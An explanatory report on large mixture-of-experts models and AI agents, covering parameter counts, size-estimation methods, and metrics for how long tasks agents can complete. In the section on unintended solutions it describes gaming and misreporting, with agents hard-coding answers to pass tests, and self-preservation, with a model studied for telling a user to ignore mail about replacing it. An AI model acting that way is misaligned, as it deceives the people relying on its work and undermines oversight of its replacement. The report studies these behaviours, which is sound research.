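# Trillion-parameter models and the ability of AI agents to plan and carry out multi-step tasks

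## Parameters, agents, plans and unintended solutions

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which word or piece of a word probably comes next in a passage. Developers can connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line, which let it look things up, write files, run other programs and continue based on the results. These systems are called AI agents, and people now use them for jobs that take dozens or hundreds of separate actions.

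The models inside these agents have also grown, and some now have more than a trillion parameters. People often claim that bigger models plan better and so finish longer tasks. They often add that more capable agents are more likely to reach their goals in ways nobody wanted. Both claims use words such as "size" and "planning" that have more than one meaning, and the interpretation of the evidence depends on which meaning is used.

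### Parameters and training compute

A language model's parameters are the numbers it stores. They start at more or less random values, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text, to improve the model's predictions. A single parameter seldom means anything. According to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* page, roughly half of the parameters in a typical mid-sized model are in the feed-forward layers, which process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, and about 38% are in the attention layers, which relate a token to the ones before it.

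A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead splits its feed-forward layers into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and uses a small router to pick a few of them for each token. Despite the name, nobody assigns the experts subjects; the router learns during training which tokens to send to each. The model's total parameters are all the numbers it stores, while its active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. The rest take up memory but require no computation for that token.

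*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1 trillion total parameters, of which 32 billion, or about 3%, are active for any given token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router selects 8 of 384 experts. The paper also compares the model with DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model of similar design. Kimi K2 has 54% more total parameters but 13% fewer active ones.

The idle parameters still help a model predict text. When the Kimi team held the active parameters fixed and added experts in small-scale experiments, the models' prediction error fell. To reach the same error, a design with 48 times as many experts as it activates needed only about 59% of the arithmetic that a design with 8 times as many did. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach in a South Korean model, whose developers increased the number of experts from 192 to 256 and kept the active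 parameters at 33 billion. But a lower error in predicting text does not guarantee that an agent will finish more of its tasks.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, is a further sense of "scale". A standard approximation is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from counting operations. To make a prediction, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes 4 more.

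Two models with a trillion total parameters each, both trained on 10 trillion tokens, can differ tenfold in training compute. If one activates 100 billion parameters per token and the other 10 billion, the first needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations and the second 6 × 10²³. Training the second on 100 trillion tokens would equalize the compute, but the models would still differ in active parameters and amount of training data. For Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, the same formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense trillion-parameter model would need about thirty times as many for the same data.

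The formula is rough. It leaves out some of the computation needed for attention over long passages, and it covers only the main stage of training on text, not the reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful attempts) that developers add later.

### The agent loop

Developers build agents to pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. A model alone cannot do this, because all it produces is text. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent built on a language model as a model plus a harness, the harness being the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools, memory and instructions. (The safety report's word for much the same thing is "scaffolding".)

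Suppose the owner of an online shop tells a coding agent that the checkout charges the wrong total whenever a customer enters a discount code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would then follow, and other agents work in much the same way. The harness combines the owner's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools into a prompt. The model reads the prompt and replies with a tool request, such as a search of the code for the word "discount". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The model then requests to open a file and finds that the program subtracts the discount after adding tax instead of before. It requests an edit and then a run of the tests. One test fails, so it requests another edit. The loop continues until the model replies with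 an ordinary message and no tool request, for instance that it has corrected the total, though the more important result is the changed code on the owner's machine.

The model retains nothing from one query to the next. In Codex, the harness resends the whole history each time, so the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the window. Before that happens, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. The people who wrote the harness therefore partly decide what information the agent keeps on a long job. Guo and colleagues list other such decisions: what the model can observe, which actions it may take, where the system stores intermediate results, and who or what checks the work.

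### Planning and execution

The checkout repair also requires two abilities that people often confuse, planning and execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying out those steps. A sensible plan for the shop would be to reproduce the fault, find the code that computes the total, correct it, and run the tests. An agent that decided to correct only the figure on the screen would fail at planning, because the customer's card would still be charged the wrong amount even if every edit were flawless. An agent that had the sensible plan but edited a similarly named file by mistake at the ninth step would fail at execution, though the two failures would look much alike to the shop owner.

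In practice, planning and execution overlap, because an agent revises its plan as results come in. Some of the planning is visible, as in Codex, which has a tool the model uses to write and update a task plan. The model may also plan in its internal calculations without the plan appearing in the text, which researchers call latent planning.

Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have mistaken failures of execution for failures of planning and reasoning. They point to an earlier experiment in which models followed the correct procedure for many steps before going wrong, and infer that the models had the plan but made errors in carrying it out. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a model could have the start of a plan and lack the rest. Their own method avoids this problem by giving the model the plan and all the facts it needs, so any later errors must be errors of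 execution.

### Two ways to measure a long task

One way to measure how far an agent gets is to count steps. Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy as the chance that a model gets a single step right. A step counts as right if the model updates correctly from its current state, even if an earlier mistake made that state wrong. Task accuracy is stricter, because it is the chance that the model has made no mistakes up to a given step. The horizon length is the first step at which task accuracy drops below a chosen threshold, usually one half. If 51 of 100 attempts are error-free after 14 steps and only 49 after 15, the horizon length is 15. Once step accuracy is high, small gains in it produce large gains in horizon length.

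The other measure is the time horizon, popularised by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR finds out how long a skilled human takes to do each of a range of tasks, runs a model on them, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, again usually half the time. Task length refers to the human's time, so an agent with a two-hour time horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a human two hours.

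There is no fixed conversion rate between the two measures. Adding up a thousand small numbers takes a thousand steps but is easy for a person, while fixing a subtle software fault can take an engineer an afternoon but require only five commands. A run counts towards horizon length only if it contains no errors, whereas the time horizon depends on the final result, so an agent that makes a mistake and then corrects it gets full credit. Because a test or grader judges that result, an agent that fools the grader also gets full credit unless the evaluators check for this.

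### Unintended solutions

A programmer asks an agent for a function that reports whether a number is prime, and supplies a test that tries 7, 12 and 31. The agent writes a function that returns stored answers for those three numbers. The function passes the test but can't determine whether other numbers, such as 13, are prime. Passing the test is a proxy for the programmer's true objective, a working prime checker, and the function satisfies only the proxy.

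The function is an unintended solution, a result that passes the stated test but defeats the test's purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses the term "specification gaming" for an action that is "unintended by a model's developers or users" and scores highly under the evaluation. This is also called "reward hacking", although some researchers keep that term for what happens during training, where a trick that earns reward becomes more likely the next time. Rewarding such tricks in training can lead to specification gaming afterwards. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to write code for particular test cases at least partly because training had rewarded it for doing so.

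The definition concerns the designers' intentions, not the agent's. It is also too broad, because it includes mistakes that happen to score well on a carelessly written test. Experimenters therefore need a way to distinguish unintended solutions from honest failures, in which the agent tries to do the task but falls short or reports that it cannot do it, and from random errors, which are unrelated to how the work is scored.

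Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues design their tasks to distinguish code fitted to a test from code with an ordinary bug. In one task, the model has three attempts at a programming problem, with feedback after each, and one of the tests has an incorrect expected answer. A correct program fails that test, and the model may withdraw instead of submitting code. A random bug would hardly ever produce that exact wrong answer, so if a program passes every test, the model almost certainly fitted it to the incorrect one.

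In another of their tasks, the model is an assistant that sorts a user's email, and a colleague writes to recommend replacing an assistant. In one version the colleague wants to replace the email assistant, and in the other an assistant for the messaging service Slack. The experimenters measure how much more often the model tells the user to ignore the message in the first version than in the second. Carelessness about email should affect both versions equally, so taking the difference removes it.

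### Two links, and what else changes with size

The claim about trillion-parameter models has two parts. The first is that larger models plan better, meaning that they choose better steps and carry out longer sequences of them. "Planning" is used loosely here to include execution. The second is that agents that are better at long tasks more often find unintended solutions, which pass the test but defeat its purpose.

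The first link is somewhat plausible, but it leaves open which kind of scale is responsible. There are arguments for and against the second. Weak agents lack the skill for many shortcuts, such as exploiting a grading program, which they would first have to find and understand. But a strong agent can more often do the task properly, so it has less need of a shortcut. Even together, the two links wouldn't prove that size itself leads to unintended solutions, because larger models might also be better at understanding what the user meant, which would make such solutions less likely.

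Testing either link is hard because developers rarely change size alone, and the data usually change too. *Kimi K3* (2026), the report on Kimi K2's much larger successor, attributes a gain of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency to a new architecture and refined training and data recipes, so comparing the two models tests all of these changes at once. Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to think at length before it answers, often changes as well. It can alter a model's behaviour without changing its size, as when DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from DeepSeek-V3. Users and testers can also adjust a model's thinking time, the amount of text it may write to itself before it answers or acts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran several models with 2,480 tokens of thinking time and again with 16,000. The harness may also differ between tests. Guo and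 colleagues point to SWE-agent, a system whose developers substantially raised a fixed model's score on a software-repair benchmark by redesigning the interface through which it viewed and edited the code.

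## What is known about the size of the largest models

Anyone can count a model's parameters if its developer releases the weights, the files that hold them. A company that only sells access to a model does not have to disclose its size, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do not. Most of the strongest agents run on these companies' models, so there are only estimates of how large the models behind those agents are.

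### Growth and shrinkage up to 2024

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion. In 2021 researchers at Google built the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts research model with about 1.6 trillion parameters. Industry reports put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 1.8 trillion. OpenAI has never confirmed that number, but people who estimate model sizes often use it as a reference point.

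In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) argued that the leading models had since shrunk by about a factor of ten. He estimated that GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, had around 200 billion parameters and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model, had around 400 billion.

These estimates are based on speed and price. To generate a token, a computer must read the active parameters from memory and calculate with them, so a smaller model runs faster and costs less. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for the later GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with at most 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil compared these figures with the calculated cost of running scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips, and concluded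 that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size.

He thought this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The error in total parameters may be larger, because speed depends mostly on the active ones. A scaled-down GPT-4 has the same ratio of active to total parameters as the original, but a model with a lower ratio could run as fast as GPT-4o with many more total parameters. Open models provide firmer evidence that models have shrunk. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both outscored the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks.

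Erdil gives a mostly economic explanation for why the leading models' parameter counts fell for a year or two while the models improved. After ChatGPT became popular, running the models took up so much of developers' budgets that it made sense to train smaller models on more data. Meta did this between Llama 2 and Llama 3, increasing the training compute of its 70-billion-parameter model without making it bigger. New research on how to divide a training budget, known as the Chinchilla scaling laws, also favoured more data and fewer parameters. Developers learned to train small models on the outputs of large ones, a technique called distillation. Once models began writing long passages of reasoning before they answered, cheap and fast tokens became more valuable.

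Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.

### Disclosed sizes in 2025 and 2026

Growth resumed among developers that publish sizes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released Kimi K2 with a trillion parameters in July 2025 and announced Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion a year later. It published K3's weights soon afterwards. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a study of how such models are built, lists 104 billion of K3's parameters as active. Thompson (2026), who maintains a large public table of language models, gives the sizes of several others and quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, as saying in November 2025 that Grok-3 and Grok-4 both used a 3-trillion-parameter model and that Grok-5 would have 6 trillion.

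| Model | Developer | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3 trillion | undisclosed | Thompson, quoting Musk |
| Grok-4 | xAI | July 2025 | 3 trillion | undisclosed | Thompson, quoting Musk |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Bai and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | Thompson |
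| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | April 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Thompson |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Thompson |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | *Kimi K3*; *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* |

The Grok figures depend on Musk's word. The rest describe models with open weights, which other people can check.

All the models in the table with known active parameter counts use only 3% to 4% of their parameters for each token. GPT-3, a dense model from 2020, used all 175 billion of its parameters, so even Kimi K3 does less arithmetic per token than GPT-3 did, despite having 16 times as many parameters in total. Trillion-parameter models also vary widely. Kimi K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as Kimi K2, so training it on the same amount of data would take more than three times the compute.

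### Estimating size from obscure facts

Speed and price depend on a company's chips, software and profit margin as well as on its model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by measuring how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model that knows the year a small town in Maine was founded must have stored it, because it can't work out the year as it could the answer to a sum. Picking one year out of 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits of information, and earlier research suggests that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The amount a model knows therefore sets a minimum on its number of parameters.

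Nobody can count everything a model knows, so Li used a sample of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. An easy one asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). He sorted the questions with six reference models of increasing capability, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six could answer.

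Li then put the questions to 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line to the results:

A = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N

where A is a model's average accuracy across the seven tiers and N is its total number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li measures its accuracy and solves the equation for N:

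N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 82.6%, so the exponent is (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159, or about 3.67. That gives roughly 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion.

To test the method, Li left out each open model in turn, fitted the line to the others and estimated the missing model's size. Half of the estimates were within a factor of about 1.5 of the true size, and 72% were within a factor of 2. The 90% interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction. For GPT-5.5, that is a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

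Because the scale is logarithmic, one percentage point of accuracy changes the estimated size by about 16%. That makes refusals a serious problem, since a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that doesn't know. The method puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.6 trillion parameters and the later Claude Opus 4.8 at only 236 billion. Li treats the estimates for the later Opus models as lower bounds because those models refuse far more often, and he does not believe the models shrank.

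### The critique and the revision

Those figures come from a revised version of Li's paper. The first version, from April 2026, used 89 open models and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. The number spread quickly on social media. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found two faults that changed the results substantially.

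One error was in the scoring. The first version subtracted a point for every wrong answer to discourage guessing. The paper stated that a model's score on a tier could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative score to zero. Small models gained most from this because they guess a lot. Scores rose from about −0.39 to 0.05 for models with under a billion parameters, but only from 0.51 to 0.57 for those with over 500 billion. This flattened the fitted line relating accuracy to size, so the same gain in accuracy implied a larger increase in size. Ten extra percentage points implied a model 4.8 times as large with the error, compared with 2.3 times without it.

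Some of the questions were also faulty. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, most of them in the harder tiers. For example, Greenland is the only accepted answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, but Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons.

Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence warn against believing this figure either, and present it as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices. Their corrected estimates also show how much training can affect the result. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 both have 671 billion parameters, because R1 is V3 with reasoning training added, yet the estimates are 564 billion for V3 and 760 billion for R1.

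In response, Li dropped the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the scoring error irrelevant, and removed 89 faulty questions. The table shows how the estimates changed, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Li's first version | Benjamin and Lawrence | Li, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion (3.2–28.7) | 1.5 trillion (0.3–8.3) | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15.1) |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion (1.4–12.1) | 1.3 trillion (0.2–7.6) | 2.0 trillion (0.6–6.3) |
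| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion (1.4–12.0) | 1.1 trillion (0.2–6.5) | 0.7 trillion (0.2–2.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 trillion (0.6–5.1) | 0.7 trillion (0.1–3.8) | 0.8 trillion (0.2–2.5) |

The revised estimates are probably the best of the three, but they still depend on the scoring. When Li restored the old penalty and let scores go below zero, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was 1.5 trillion again. He prefers no penalty because adding one improves the line's fit only slightly at best. It also requires two extra choices, the size of the penalty and whether to stop scores at zero, which can change the estimates several-fold. At the top of the range, the line depends on DeepSeek V4 Pro and two Kimi models of about a trillion parameters each, so an estimate of several trillion is an extrapolation. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released after the revision, would be a useful test.

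These estimates can be partly checked against Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok-3 and Grok-4. Li's revised estimates are 2.1 trillion for Grok-3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok-4. Both are too low if Musk is right, but his figure is well within Li's intervals. Thompson, who weighs prices, benchmark scores, available hardware and private information from the laboratories, had estimated 3 trillion for both models before Musk's statement. He had assumed that Grok-4 was Grok-3 with further training, so his two estimates are better counted as one good guess.

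### What size predicts

For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters predict factual recall better than active parameters do. Across 41 such models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores (R² of 0.67) and active parameters for 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence think the gap is partly an artifact, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers R² by itself. In Li's first version, the typical error in estimated size was only about 13% larger with active parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence still accept the finding, since a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters recalls about as much as a dense model of that size. The likely reason is that the experts a model doesn't use for one token hold facts it needs for another.

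But an agent that repairs software or books travel needs more than facts. Li also tested how well size predicts open models' scores on several standard benchmarks. R² was 0.90 for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, though only ten models had published scores. It was 0.71 for MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and 0.52 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require more reasoning. Among models of the same size, GPQA scores rose by about 2 percentage points a month, while SimpleQA scores hardly changed. Better training evidently improved the reasoning of models of a given size but not their knowledge. Extra thinking time didn't add much knowledge either, raising accuracy on Li's own questions by an average of 2.3 points across 30 models.

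Li's comparison did not include an agent benchmark. Judging from the GPQA result, size would probably predict agents' scores less well than it predicts factual recall, because using tools and recovering from mistakes depend on reasoning and training, and because harnesses differ. Nobody can test this properly on the strongest agents without knowing how large they are.

### Size as a variable

Studies can treat parameter count as a measured variable only for models whose developers disclose it, preferably within a family that shares data and training methods. Estimates for closed models can roughly separate 100 billion parameters from 5 trillion, but they can't rank close competitors by size. Moonshot acknowledges in *Kimi K3* that its model trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Li's revised estimate for Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion parameters, with an interval of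 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, so Fable 5 could have less than half as many parameters as Kimi K3 or four times as many. Its training compute is even less certain, because Li's method measures neither active parameters nor the amount of training data. So if Fable 5 completes more tasks than Kimi K3, that isn't evidence for or against the claim that larger models make better agents.

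## Why small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer tasks

The theoretical case for expecting larger models to complete much longer tasks comes from arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes a task of t steps with probability pᵗ. An agent with 99% step accuracy would complete a 10-step task in about 90% of attempts, but a 100-step task in only about 37%.

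To find the longest task the agent can complete at a required success rate s, set pᵗ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so the horizon length is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues derive this formula from two assumptions, that step accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the agent never corrects a mistake. It gives these horizons:

| Step accuracy | Step error | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
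|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 693 | 223 |

When step accuracy is close to 100%, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the step error, so halving the error doubles the horizon. A given percentage-point gain in accuracy helps a weak agent much less. Raising step accuracy from 50% to 60% only lengthens the horizon from 1 step to about 1.4.

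Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests with short questions can make progress look slower than it is. If a model's step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the second improvement is half as large as the first, but each doubles the horizon. The formula doesn't imply that the error rate will keep halving, though. If unclear instructions or unreliable tools made even the best model fail one step in a thousand, the 50% horizon could never exceed 693 steps.

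### From model size to step error

Applying this arithmetic to parameter counts also requires knowing how the error rate per step changes with model size. It may follow a pattern like that of scaling laws, which are formulas researchers fit to the results of many training runs. These laws typically show a model's error in predicting text falling as a small power of its size, so each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the reducible part of that error by the same fraction.

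As a hypothetical example, suppose that step error followed such a law with an exponent of −0.3:

step error = c × N^(−0.3)

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Ten times the parameters would multiply the error by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5. If a model with 10 billion parameters had a step error of 2%, one with 100 billion would have 1% and one with a trillion would have 0.5%. Their 50% horizons would be about 34, 69 and 138 steps.

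The exponent here is invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and the result depends heavily on it. With an exponent of −0.1, ten times the parameters would lengthen the horizon by only about 26%. Neither Sinha and colleagues' paper nor METR's paper on time horizons gives a measured law relating the number of parameters to the error rate per step in real agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues chose not to fit one even to their own artificial task, because they had at most four model sizes from any one family.

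Scaling laws for text prediction can't fill this gap, because they average the error over all tokens, most of which don't determine whether a step succeeds. A model might get better at predicting an author's choice of adjectives without getting better at choosing which file to edit. The horizon grows very quickly as step accuracy approaches 100%, but even in the favourable example, doubling the horizon takes ten times as many parameters.

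### The argument that long outputs must fail

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and prominent critic of large language models, used the same formula in 2023 to argue that they are unreliable for long outputs. A model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance of introducing an error. If that chance is 1% and the model can't recover from errors, a 1,000-token answer has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being correct.

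Sinha and colleagues reply that, by the same formula, lower error rates make longer tasks possible. With an error rate of 0.01% per token, the same answer would be right about 90% of the time. LeCun is right that a long enough task will almost certainly fail at any fixed error rate, but a low enough error rate makes success almost certain on a task of any given length. We can't tell from the formula alone which tasks will remain out of reach.

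Both arguments also assume that errors are never corrected. In practice, a model can redo a calculation after finding that the total is implausible, and an agent can run its code and use the error message to fix it. LeCun's conclusion is therefore too strong for systems that check their work, and calculations based on step accuracy alone may underestimate their horizon.

### A half-life for AI agents

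The same idea applies when human time replaces the number of steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon using 170 tasks, which take skilled humans anywhere from a second to 30 hours. For each agent, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating its success rate to task length:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

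Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He assumed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human work is the same however far it has got. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

success rate = 2^(−t / h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the original curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

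The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.5)), whatever its hazard rate, which can be tested against METR's data. The table of steps above has the same ratio in every row. The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises, to about a seventh of the 50% horizon for 90% success and a seventieth for 99%. An agent with a one-hour half-life could do tasks of about 19 minutes with 80% reliability, but only tasks of about 52 seconds with 99% reliability.

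If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be about three times shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, the horizons were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a factor of about four, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

### The test against Claude Opus 4.5

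Claude Opus 4.5 fitted the prediction much worse. METR (2026) put its 50% horizon on the original task suite at 4 hours 49 minutes. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's figure as only 27 minutes, about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

Both numbers are imprecise. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so a few unexpected results on short or long tasks can flatten the curve and move the horizons further apart.

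METR (2026) later found a mistake in its fitting method that had made every curve slightly too shallow. This had generally lowered the 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of strong models, so the original figures for Opus 4.5 probably exaggerate the gap between the two. But the mistake doesn't explain the whole gap. After the correction, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, again about a tenth as long.

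METR then tested how much failures on very easy tasks affected these figures by counting all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better, because the fitted curve no longer had to account for failures on short tasks. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about a tenth to over a fifth.

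Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. METR found that one person's time on a task can easily differ from the typical time by a factor of two or three, and it has only estimated times for some tasks. A rough correction for this noise gave Opus 4.6 horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, the second about a sixth of the first. The correction is an extrapolation, and METR warns against relying on the exact values. Still, some of the gap between the horizons probably comes from measurement error rather than the agent's behaviour.

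### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Two tasks that take a human the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Suppose half of the tasks are hard for it, with a half-life of 1 hour, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. Each task has a constant hazard, but the combined success rate falls to 80% at a task length of about 41 minutes and to 50% at about 3 hours 14 minutes. The ratio of these lengths is about a fifth, instead of the third that a single constant hazard would give. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, while the easy ones keep the average up at longer lengths. A wider spread of difficulty can bring the ratio down to a tenth.

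METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives direct evidence of such a spread. Of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed all six times in six attempts on fewer than 2% of them.

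A mixture of tasks can also look like a hazard that falls during each task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which allow the hazard to change over time:

success rate = exp(−(t / c)ᵏ)

Here c sets the timescale. A k of 1 means a constant hazard, while a k below 1 means that failure becomes less likely the further the agent gets. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. Every model had a k below 1, and the values for AI agents clustered around 0.6. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon. A ratio of a tenth would need a k of about 0.48, yet Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents, which puzzled Ord.

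Hamilton also asked whether larger models have a lower hazard, just as large animals seem to suppress failures among their many cells. In his fits, k changed little over the years while the overall hazard fell, which is consistent with better models failing less often at every stage. But the fits don't show whether the extra parameters were responsible, because the models also differed in training and many of their sizes are undisclosed.

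Ord warned in his first paper that mixing easy and hard tasks would make the hazard appear to fall. In the preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a success curve alone can't distinguish this effect from a hazard that actually falls within each task. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help distinguish them. If every task has its own constant hazard, then an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. The task length at which it succeeds on both of two runs half the time should therefore be half its ordinary 50% horizon. A longer length suggests that the hazard rises during a task, and a shorter length suggests that it falls.

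Zhao found no convincing sign of a falling hazard in METR's data. For the five strongest models in the original data, the results suggested a rising hazard. This conclusion depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. In METR's newer data, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that humans had completed under timed conditions.

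### Errors that agents undo, and errors that breed errors

Correcting errors can help an agent complete longer tasks as much as making fewer errors can. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then contain a lasting error, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. A harness that runs tests after every edit might achieve this without changing the model. Under the hypothetical scaling law above, getting the same improvement from size alone would take roughly 2,000 times as many parameters.

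Recovery alone doesn't explain the gap between the two horizons. If the agent is equally likely to repair an error at any point, their ratio remains about a third. The ratio falls only if early errors are more often fatal than later ones, for example when an agent misreads the request at the start but can catch later coding errors with tests.

Agents seem to have become better at trying something else when an action fails. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later reasoning model o1. Repeating an action that had already failed was the main problem in 12 of the GPT-4 runs but only 2 of the o1 runs. However, giving up too early was more common with o1, at 16 runs compared with 8. The sample is small, and o1's failures were on harder tasks.

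Errors can also make further errors more likely, as Sinha and colleagues observed in their experiments. This doesn't change the horizon length if the first mistake counts as failure. It matters on METR's tasks, where an agent might recover from one mistake but not from several. The hazard would then start low and rise as mistakes accumulated, which would bring the 50% and 80% horizons closer together. With a Weibull k of 2, the 80% horizon would be more than half of the 50% horizon. This effect therefore can't explain on its own why Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon, although it could still occur if the tasks vary widely in difficulty.

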